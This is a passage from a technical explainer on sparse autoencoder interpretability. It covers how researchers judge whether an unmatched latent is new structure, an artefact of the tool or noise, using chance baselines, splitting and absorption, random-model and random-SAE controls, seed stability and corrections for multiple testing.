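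A fourth method compares text labels. A text-embedding model $g$ turns the labels $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ into vectors, and the score is $\cos(g(\ell_i), g(\ell_j))$. This requires neither a shared activation space nor a shared text, so it can also compare a catalogue with a taxonomy. But the score can be no more reliable than the labels. The Gemma 2 2B latent that one model labelled as scientific reporting and two others as Markdown formatting could fail to match itself. Vague labels cause false matches, because two unrelated latents labelled "specific contexts" would match perfectly.

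### What chance would produce

A score means little without knowing what unrelated latents would score. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The best cosine between one random direction and $N$ others is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}$$

For $d$ = 4,096 and $N$ = 65,536, the highest cosine expected by chance is $\sqrt{22.2/4{,}096}$, or about 0.07. Comparing all 65,536 latents in one dictionary with all 65,536 in another raises it only to about 0.10. By this standard, a cosine of 0.3 would be overwhelming evidence of a match.

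The standard is too lenient because it assumes that the directions are spread evenly through the space. In practice, decoder directions tend to concentrate where the activations vary most. If the variances along the principal directions are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, the space behaves roughly as though it had only this many dimensions:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

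Suppose 100 of the 4,096 directions share 90 per cent of the variance equally and the others share the remaining 10 per cent. The effective number of dimensions is then about 123, which raises the best chance cosine among 65,536 entries from 0.07 to about 0.4. A component common to all the directions raises it further. For example, if every unit-length direction had a component of 0.5 along the same axis, two otherwise unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.25.

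Researchers can estimate a stricter baseline by drawing random vectors with the same average and covariance as the decoder directions and recording how well each one matches the catalogue. A cosine of 0.3 may be quite common among these random vectors.

Activity scores need a baseline too. If two unrelated latents are active on shares $p$ and $q$ of the tokens, their expected Jaccard overlap is about

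$$\frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

Two latents that activate independently will still overlap by chance. Their expected Jaccard similarity (the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is) is about 0.005 when each is active on 1 per cent of tokens, but about 0.11 when each is active on 20 per cent. Dense latents can therefore seem related when they are not.

### One "months" latent and twelve narrower ones

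A good baseline protects against false matches but not against feature splitting. Suppose one catalogue has a "months" latent that is active on 1,200 tokens, all names of months. Another catalogue has twelve latents, one for each month, and each is active on 100 of the same tokens. The "months" and "January" latents share 100 of the 1,200 tokens on which either is active, so their Jaccard overlap is 100/1,200, or about 0.083. The other eleven months give the same result. If a researcher counts anything below 0.1 as novel, "months" will be novel relative to the second catalogue, and all twelve narrow latents will be novel relative to the first.

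A Jaccard overlap can never exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. So when a latent splits evenly into more than ten parts, each part's overlap with the original latent is below 0.1, however well the parts fit together. Correlation has a similar weakness.

Two simple remedies are to compare the broad latent with a group of narrow ones, or to measure containment, the share of the narrower latent's tokens on which the broader latent is also active. The table assumes that each latent is either on or off and that months are rare in the text.

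| Comparison | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Months" and "January", Jaccard overlap | 0.083 | Novel at a threshold of 0.1 |
| "Months" and "January", correlation | 0.29 | No match at a threshold of 0.7 |
| "January" tokens on which "months" is active | 1.00 | "January" is part of "months" |
| "Months" and all twelve together, Jaccard overlap | 1.00 | Same concept |

Peng and colleagues used containment to find pairs of broader and narrower latents within a single dictionary. In each pair, the broader latent had to be active on at least 70 per cent of the narrower one's examples, after a statistical allowance for small samples, and the narrower latent on no more than half of the broader one's examples. They also required the broader latent to be at least five times as common on the narrower one's examples as in the whole collection, because a latent that is active on nearly everything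 would otherwise contain every other. They found 114,762 pairs in the Gemini dictionary of 131,072 latents, some of which form a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. The same calculation could compare latents from two catalogues.

### A novelty rule in use

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) uses a Jaccard threshold of 0.1 to decide which latents are novel. An Expander SAE saves storage by limiting each decoder direction to a few coordinates. In the most compressed version for Pythia-70M, a small language model, each direction uses 7 of the 512 coordinates. Mendoza-Smith wanted to know whether this version learned different features from an ordinary SAE, whose directions can use all 512.

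Cosine similarity would have exaggerated the difference. A direction that uses 7 coordinates can have a cosine of at most $\sqrt{7/512}$, or 0.12, with one spread evenly over all 512, whatever the two represent. Mendoza-Smith therefore compared activity on 128,000 tokens. A latent counted as novel if its Jaccard overlap was below 0.1 with every latent in the ordinary SAE, and as shared if it was above 0.5 with at least one. Of the 4,096 latents, 3,424 were novel, 22 were shared, and 650 fell in between.

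Mendoza-Smith checked the rule against two baselines, which make the result much less striking. The first replaced each latent's active tokens with a random set of the same size. About 97 per cent of these random sets counted as novel, compared with 85 per cent of the real latents (other measurements in the paper put the real figure at 81 or 84 per cent). Rare latents count as novel very easily, and most of the novel ones were active on less than 1 per cent of tokens. The second baseline compared two ordinary SAEs with different random starting points, and 68 per cent of latents counted as novel. So the compressed design accounts for perhaps 17 percentage points of the 85. With 50 coordinates per direction, the rate was no higher than between two ordinary SAEs, and with 200 it was lower.

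The rule also doesn't account for splitting. One novel latent activates on the first part of contractions, such as "doesn" in "doesn't". Its highest overlap with any latent in the ordinary SAE is 0.082, almost exactly the figure in the months example. Mendoza-Smith concludes that the ordinary SAE mostly misses this feature. But the ordinary SAE might have separate latents for "don", "doesn" and "isn", which a comparison with one latent at a time would not reveal.

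As a reliability check, Mendoza-Smith split the text in half and calculated the ratio of how often each latent was active in the two halves, where 1 means equally often. The contraction latent scored 0.98. A latent that was active on "int", "lib", line breaks and other tokens with no apparent connection scored 0.995, the highest of the paper's five novel examples. The check shows whether a latent's frequency is stable, but not whether the latent responds to the same thing in both halves. Even a latent that was active on a random 1 per cent of tokens would score close to 1.

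### Absorption

Splitting can leave a catalogue without a broad entry, whereas feature absorption leaves the broad entry in place but with gaps. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words beginning with S and another for the word "short", with perpendicular directions $p$ and $c$, each of length 1. On "short", both latents should be active at a strength of 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" latent instead points halfway between $p$ and $c$, it can reconstruct the same activation alone at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. This lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favours an S latent that does not activate on "short". The gap is easy to overlook because every example in the S latent's catalogue entry still begins with S.

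Absorption can cause both false matches and missed matches. The altered "short" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with $p$, so at a threshold of 0.7 it would match another dictionary's latent for all words beginning with S. Its cosine with $c$ is also 0.71, so it only just matches an ordinary "short" latent. If it absorbed a second broad feature of the same strength, such as "adjective", its cosine with $c$ would fall to 0.58 and it would no longer match the ordinary latent.

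*A is for Absorption* (2024), by David Chanin and colleagues, measures splitting and absorption in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs using words' first letters, which are always known. The researchers trained probes to recognise a letter from only $k$ latents, increasing $k$ one at a time. If an extra latent raised the probe's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) by more than a set amount, they concluded that the SAE had split the letter between latents. A second latent clearly improved the probe for L but made little difference for N. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs, and absorption in SAEs that were wider and sparser. A broad concept can therefore be harder to find in a wider SAE, at least within the range of sizes tested.

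### Moving latents between dictionaries

Similarity scores only suggest that two latents do the same job. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using a method they call stitching. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the effect on the smaller one's reconstructions.

Suppose that a small SAE has only "French text" and "Cooking" from the toy dictionary, and the activation is (3, 4, 2). The SAE's copy is (3, 4, 0), with a squared error of 4. Adding a "Numerals" latent at a strength of 2 reduces the error to 0, so that latent adds new information. Adding "French recipes" at a strength of 5 instead changes the copy to (6, 8, 0) and raises the error to 29, because the small SAE already represented this information and now counts it twice. "French recipes" can still replace the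 two original latents, because it rebuilds (3, 4, 0) on its own.

Leask and colleagues call the first kind of latent novel and the second kind a reconstruction latent. They compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination of latents would have taken far too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. When they added latents one at a time from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768, latents whose highest cosine similarity to any in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the copy, and the rest tended to make it worse. For Gemma they set the threshold at 0.4. A latent with a highest similarity of 0.5 would count as novel in GPT-2 but not in Gemma, so researchers cannot safely apply one model's threshold to another.

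They then turned smaller GPT-2 dictionaries into larger ones, in four stages from 768 to 12,288 latents. At each stage they added the novel latents and then exchanged groups of similar latents. Both steps improved the copies on average. The smaller dictionaries had missed some information and described other information too coarsely.

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which ordinary splitting would not explain. The researchers illustrate the likely cause with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need only six latents, but two must be active for each coloured shape. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one needs to be active. The larger dictionary is sparser and does better on the training loss, but it has no latent for "blue" alone.

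To look for latents that combine several features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, treating each direction as an activation. This meta-SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts often resembled latents from smaller SAEs. So a pattern that matches no single catalogue entry may be a combination of several.

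Such a breakdown can leave out what makes a concept distinctive, though, since "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" also describe Max Planck. Before dismissing an unmatched direction as a combination, a researcher should check how much of it the known directions account for and whether the remainder affects the model.

### Whether a catalogue can be complete

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and made of units that cannot be divided further. Their stitching results suggest that smaller dictionaries are incomplete, and their meta-SAE results suggest that the latents in larger ones can often be divided. They conclude that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a canonical set, and they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. If they are right, there may be no final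 catalogue that could show a pattern to be new.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of a few directions from one fixed set, which they call atoms:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i, \qquad \text{with at most } K \text{ of the } z_i(x) \text{ above zero}$$

They prove that if the atoms occur in enough combinations and strengths, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ entries at a time. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries in total would need at least $2K$ of them on some inputs.

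This rules out the "blue square" solution under the theory's assumptions. A single latent can reproduce blue and square together exactly only if their strengths always keep the same ratio. But ordinary SAEs don't have to reconstruct activations exactly, so the sparsity penalty can favour a combined latent such as "French recipes" even though it introduces a small error.

The team's second result therefore concerns dictionaries that are too small and only roughly accurate. It assumes that the SAE may use as many latents at once as there are atoms in each activation, and has no penalty that rewards using fewer. A dictionary with $m$ entries then recovers atom $i$ if the atom is common enough:

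$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain atom $i$, with atoms numbered from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the first $m$. Larger dictionaries should thus keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$th atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of atoms that a dictionary of $m$ latents is guaranteed to recover grows only as $\sqrt{m}$. For 131,072 latents, that is about 362 times an unknown constant. The team found much better recovery in simulations and says the bound is probably far from the true number.

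The experiments support the theory better than the guarantee does. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the two embedding models. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of the Gemini directions and 69 per cent of the Nemotron directions had a match in every larger dictionary at a cosine of 0.7. Matching by correlation of activity instead gave 60 and 66 per cent. A smaller share of directions persisted when the starting dictionary was larger. In the dictionaries of 32,768 latents, only 48 per cent of the Gemini directions and 39 per cent of the Nemotron directions had matches in both larger dictionaries.

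They also trained SAEs on different collections of text, and between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions matched. Principal components from the same collections mostly did not match at all, and never more than 15 per cent did. This suggests that the uneven spread of the activations does not explain the agreement. However, principal components are an imperfect baseline because they must all be perpendicular and there were far fewer of them, so each had fewer possible matches.

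The most interesting prediction is that broad latents lost to splitting should return in larger dictionaries. The team tested it on the first letters of words, on cities and on species. The table shows how many of the words with each two-letter beginning activated the best Gemini latent for words beginning with "a".

| Latents in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
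| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary of 2,048 latents, separate latents covered most of the words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". The largest dictionary had narrow latents as well as the broad "begins with a" latent. The proposed explanation is that a small dictionary mixes atoms into "molecules", and a large enough dictionary separates them. A researcher with only the middle dictionary would have found no good match for "begins with a", although both a smaller and a larger dictionary had one.

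The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents at once as the largest. The main cause of splitting may therefore be too strict a limit on active latents, rather than too few dictionary entries. This would help reconcile the theory with *A is for Absorption*, which found more absorption in sparser SAEs. It also suggests that the combinations Leask and colleagues found may come from the sparsity setting rather than the dictionary's size. This remains unsettled for language models' internal activations, because Peng and colleagues tested only the final output of embedding models. They name internal activations as the next step.

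Even if the theory is correct, a catalogue would be complete only if it had room for every atom, and nobody knows how many there are. The theory does imply that a missing match is more surprising for a common latent than for a rare one. In the dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more, a latent's frequency predicted well whether it persisted, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.92. A rare latent with no counterpart may simply be too rare for the other dictionary. If a common latent has no counterpart, splitting, absorption or a combination of known entries is a more likely explanation than a lack of room in the other dictionary.

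## How can structure be told from an artefact of the tool, or from noise?

A latent that matches no known feature, even after a search that allows for splitting and absorption, may not reflect anything the model learned. It may be an artefact of the SAE or a coincidence in the sample of text. Researchers can check for this by running an SAE on an untrained model, by retraining the SAE to see whether the latent returns, and by calculating how often such a pattern would occur by chance.

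### SAEs on models with random weights

When Bricken and colleagues compared a shuffled one-layer model with the trained one, labelling scores separated the two clearly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried larger models, from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions. (A token's embedding is the vector that represents it when it enters the model.)

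| Version | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Fully re-randomised | Random numbers replace every weight | The architecture and the typical size of the weights |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Random numbers replace all other weights | What the model learned about single tokens |
| Step 0 | The weights are those from before training | The architecture |
| Noise control | Each token gets a new random embedding every time it occurs | The trained weights, but no stable link to the text |

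They trained SAEs at several depths on 100 million tokens, with 32 latents active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 latents from each SAE, and the team scored the labels by fuzzing, the test that uses highlighted tokens.

In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. In the largest models, the scores overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The SAEs also explained similar shares of the variance in trained and randomised models. So a convincing label and a good reconstruction are not enough to show that a latent reflects something the model learned.

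The latents themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activity, over its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. A latent active only on "nature" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models it stayed lower, so many of their latents probably responded to one token or a few. High entropy is not enough by itself either, because the noise control also had it. But random weights are a less likely source of a latent with both high entropy and a good labelling score.

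Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random models have interpretable latents at all. One is that text already has the sparse structure that SAEs look for, and random weights preserve it. Suppose an input is the sum of a few feature directions and some noise, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $D$ holds the directions and $z$ holds the features' strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

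$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The strengths $z$ are the same as before, and only the directions have changed. An SAE can find the new directions as easily as the old ones.

The other reason is that a random network makes its input look sparser than it was. In a toy test, the researchers passed artificial data through a small random network and trained SAEs on the output. The SAEs' descriptions were only slightly sparser for data built from sparse features than for Gaussian noise. The researchers leave open which reason matters more in language models.

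Heap and colleagues' result concerns average scores, and they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models. Random weights could easily yield a latent for the token "bridge", but it is much harder to see how they could yield Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent, because nothing in a random model would connect the bridge's Korean name with its English name or a photograph. They also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They point out that a useful chess concept, such as a knight's fork, may not be sparse in the raw input the way an unusual word is.

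### SAEs with random parts

The opposite experiment keeps the trained model and randomises part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them, with some features common and others very rare. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

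All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 43 per cent. An SAE can miss most features and still reconstruct well because, with these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all feature activity. Explained variance therefore could not have identified TopK as the best dictionary.

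Rarity is only one reason a tool can miss features. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active latents, recovered 3.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues built baselines that should be bad at finding them. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, but held part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. In the Frozen Decoder, every latent keeps a random direction, and training adjusts only which inputs activate it. In the Frozen Encoder, every latent responds to a fixed random mixture of the activation's coordinates, and training adjusts the latent's threshold and the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each direction can turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting direction (a cosine similarity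 of at least 0.8).

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. Probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept, such as a text's sentiment. A probing score of 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether swapping latent values can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with Paris.

| SAE | Free to learn | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
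|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Encoder, and directions within 37° | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | Encoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | Thresholds and directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baselines came close to trained SAEs, which is a fairer description than Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that they match. The paper cites baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, the probing score belongs to the Frozen Decoder and the editing score to the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and no single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on everything. Across the models and layers tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

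The baselines can also learn more than their names suggest. Under the Soft-Frozen rule, a latent's direction can combine its random start $r$ with a perpendicular feature direction $v$:

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

This has a length of 1 and is within the limit, yet its cosine with the feature is 0.6, far higher than chance would produce in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The latent can therefore represent the feature in part, even though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of a given feature. Their tighter version, with a minimum cosine of 0.95, is more persuasive because it limits the feature's share to at most 0.31, and the SAE still scored 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing.

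The Frozen Decoder has a similar weakness, since labelling and probing depend on when a latent is active, and the Frozen Decoder is free to learn when its latents are active. The Frozen Encoder is the strictest control for those two measures, but about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7 on labelling. The trained model's activations contain so much meaningful information that even a random mixture of their coordinates can pick some of it up. Probing also selects the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and among that many, a few will follow almost any concept by luck. An unmatched latent should therefore have to beat the best latents in a random dictionary of the same size, which is much harder than beating chance.

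After 5 per cent of the steps in one SAE training run, variance explained had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. If an SAE's latents depend that much on their starting values, an SAE with different ones should end up with different latents.

### Training the SAE again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting values, differed. They paired the latents one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the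 32,768 latents passed. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35 per cent of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of having a counterpart in each other SAE, only about 1.3 per cent (0.58⁸) would have had none. So the latents must differ greatly in stability, with some reappearing in nearly every SAE and a large group hardly ever reappearing.

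The least active latents were mostly unshared. Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features allows for this, because it predicts that SAEs will agree only on the most common features. But frequency doesn't fully explain which latents are shared, because many unshared latents were active more often than typical shared ones.

Smaller dictionaries, fewer active latents and longer training all increased the overlap. SAEs with the older penalty on activity also overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used that penalty with smaller dictionaries and found more than 90 per cent of latents in common.

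More varied training data also helps. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on activations from 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, keeping the number of training steps the same. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a close match in the reference rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Yet at 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already nearly as good as the reference's, and labelling scores were sometimes better. So an SAE can do well on the usual measures even if almost none of its latents match those that more data would produce.

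Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data will eventually make two SAEs agree if training finds the best possible dictionary and only one such dictionary exists, apart from the order of its latents. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to training's failure to find the best dictionary. The SAE loss has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve, and training can settle in any of them.

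Researchers can also train for stability. Paulo and Belrose cite work by Marks and colleagues, who got better SAEs by training two TopK SAEs together and pushing them to agree. But agreement between SAEs trained this way is not independent evidence that the latents are real. Shared starting values cause the same problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed, which may partly explain why latents match across its layers.

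### Unstable latents that may still be real

Paulo and Belrose call a latent without a counterpart an orphan. One orphan was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.10. Orphans had lower labelling scores than shared latents on average, but many scored highly. Given the experiments with random models, a high score is only weak evidence that the model learned the concept. It does suggest that the latent responds to a specific kind of text, for which the other SAE has no single latent.

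A large supply of rare features could produce this result even if every orphan were real. In the Pythia dictionary, 35 per cent is about 11,500 latents. If each SAE filled those places with a random selection from a million rare features, each selected feature would have only about a 9 per cent chance of appearing in at least one of the eight other SAEs. More than 90 per cent of the selected features would therefore be orphans. Nobody knows whether a model as small as Pythia 160M has close to a million features.

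Two SAEs may also describe the same activity along different axes. Suppose one has latents in the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other has (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The highest cosine between them is 0.67, so none of the latents count as shared, although both sets span the same three-dimensional space. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a study by Gerasimov and colleagues found this ambiguity in real SAEs. Latents that changed with the seed fell into groups, and the low-dimensional spaces these groups occupied reappeared across seeds. In such a case the space is a real property of the model, but the choice of one latent within it is arbitrary. The same study found that unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction or prediction.

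Changing the training text might help tell whether an unstable latent reflects a rare concept or an arbitrary axis. If the concept is rare, the latent should become more stable in SAEs trained on text where the concept is common. If the axis is arbitrary, it should keep changing with the seed.

A latent that is stable across seeds may still be an artefact. Training favours absorption, so the same gap in a "begins with S" latent could appear with every seed. TopK also recovered the most true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, yet it was less stable than older SAEs in Paulo and Belrose's tests. The settings differed, but the contrast is a good reason not to choose an SAE for stability alone.

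### Testing a cluster on the data that produced it

Noise can look like structure if researchers use the same data to find a pattern and to test it. Suppose that 200 numbers come from a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that they contain no groups. A clustering method set to find two clusters will cut them near zero, leaving about 100 on each side. The two halves will have averages of about 0.80 and −0.80 and standard deviations of about 0.60. A t-test for the difference between them gives

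$$t = \frac{0.80 - (-0.80)}{0.60\sqrt{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100}}} \approx 19$$

The cut guarantees a large difference between the two groups, because it puts all the high numbers in one and all the low ones in the other. A t of 19 therefore doesn't show that there are two clusters. The usual benchmark, that t falls outside the range from −2 to 2 only about 5 per cent of the time when both groups come from the same bell curve, applies to groups chosen in advance.

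The usual remedy is held-out testing, or testing a pattern on data that played no part in finding it, but this is easy to get wrong. If the researcher draws 200 new numbers, cuts them at zero again and compares the halves, t will again be about 19. The groups have to be defined by something other than the numbers being tested. For example, the researcher could read the texts behind the original clusters and conclude that one is mostly legal and the other mostly medical. A colleague who has not seen the activations then sorts new texts into legal and medical, and a t-test compares the two groups' activations. If the original clusters were noise, the legal and medical labels will be unrelated to the activations, and t will usually be between −2 and 2.

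Researchers can also run the whole procedure on noise and see how well it appears to work. Cutting a bell curve in the middle leaves about 36 per cent of the original variance within the halves, so real clusters need to leave less than that. Two equal groups centred on −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a total variance of 10, and a cut at zero leaves only about a tenth of it within the halves. For real activations, the noise should have the same average and covariance as the data, because a long, thin cloud splits more neatly than a round one even when it contains no groups.

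### Searching a whole dictionary

Held-out text does not remove the risk of luck when the search is large. Suppose a researcher tests each of 65,536 latents to see whether it is more active on text about fraud, and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.001. If none of the latents has any connection with fraud, about

$$65{,}536 \times 0.001 \approx 66$$

will pass anyway. Each would look convincing alone, and someone who read its strongest examples with fraud in mind would probably find a few that fitted.

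The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive at 5 per cent, each latent would need a p-value below 0.05/65,536, or about 0.0000008. Many real but weak effects would fail. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

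$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

Here $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ is the acceptable share of false positives among the latents that pass. If 200 latents pass out of 65,536 tested, with $q$ at 0.05, the cut-off is about 0.00015. Chance alone would produce about 10 results below that cut-off, which is 5 per cent of 200.

Testing the candidates again on new text is often simpler. If the 66 false positives had to pass the 0.001 threshold again, an average of 0.07 would survive. This works only if the researcher fixes the list of candidates before looking at the new text. The number of tests also has to include unreported ones. Someone who tries ten layers and three dictionary sizes before finding an interesting latent has searched 30 dictionaries.

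### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. When they analysed the scan without correcting for the number of statistical tests, they found places in the fish's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

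The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. It therefore proposes that researchers apply their method to $B$ randomised networks as well as to the real one, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 100 randomised networks does as well as the real one, the p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01.

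The test removed some apparent findings from probes and weakened others. In BERT, an older language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews performed well above chance at every layer, but were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better than those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. A third experiment used Pythia 160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. Adding random layers on top of them reduced this to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the model.

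The comparison with the salmon fits only some of these cases. The fish's brain contained no information about the photographs, so any relation between them was luck, which a correction for multiple tests removes. A random language model does receive the text. The word "terrible" enters it as a distinctive vector, and a probe can learn to recognise that word even after random layers have transformed it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also makes this distinction. Its opening example, a weak correlation between a random BERT's activations and sentiment, would no longer be significant after correction. In its harder cases, the effects are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. Heap and colleagues' latents belong with these harder cases, because the pattern exists but training may not have produced it.

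The paper also claims that the evidence often fits several incompatible explanations. In its example, a network has two internal units, A and B, that each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Explanations that include only A, only B, or both all predict every output correctly, so collecting more inputs and outputs would not distinguish them. But if a researcher sets B to 1 while the input is 0, the output changes to 1, and the explanation that includes only A wrongly predicts 0. Setting A to 1 instead rules out the explanation that includes only B.

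It is less certain that SAEs have this problem. Different seeds would produce different dictionaries if many dictionaries were equally good, but also if there were one best dictionary and training usually missed it. Under the assumptions of Peng and colleagues' theory, there is only one efficient dictionary. We would need empirical evidence, rather than the salmon argument, to determine whether language models meet those assumptions.

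The proposed test also needs to be adapted for a search through a dictionary. With $B$ randomised networks, the p-value cannot fall below 1/($B$ + 1), so testing 65,536 latents separately with a Bonferroni correction would take about 1.3 million networks. Recording only the best-scoring latent from each randomised network needs far fewer. If a latent in the real model scores higher than the best from each of 19 randomised networks, its p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, which already allows for the size of the search. The score must be one that training affects. Labelling scores would be a poor choice because they are high even in random models.

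The paper does not apply these standards to exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. A list of unmatched latents is exploratory in this sense. The tests become necessary when someone claims that a latent on the list is new structure.

### What passing and failing mean

| Test | Unlikely after a pass | Still possible after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised model | The text or the architecture alone produced the pattern | The SAE split or distorted something the model learned |
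| SAE with random parts | The score came from having many latents to choose from | The same pattern would appear in an untrained model |
| New random seeds | The pattern depended on the starting values | The training loss favours the same error every time |
| Held-out text, with correction for the number of tests | The pattern was luck | An artefact that recurs in any text |

No single test is enough. For example, the sparsity penalty produced the crosscoder latents that wrongly appeared exclusive to a chat model, so they could easily reappear with a new seed and on new text. To expose them, Minder and colleagues had to measure directly whether the base model's activations contained the same concepts.

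Failing a test is often harder to interpret than passing. The trained model may still use a single-token latent that also appears in a randomised model, and an orphan may represent a real but rare concept. Rare latents can also fail the statistical tests for lack of data. A latent active on one token in ten million will have only about ten examples in a sample of 100 million tokens. If the researcher uses half the sample to describe the latent, about five examples remain to test the description.

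## What happens when there is an official taxonomy to match against?

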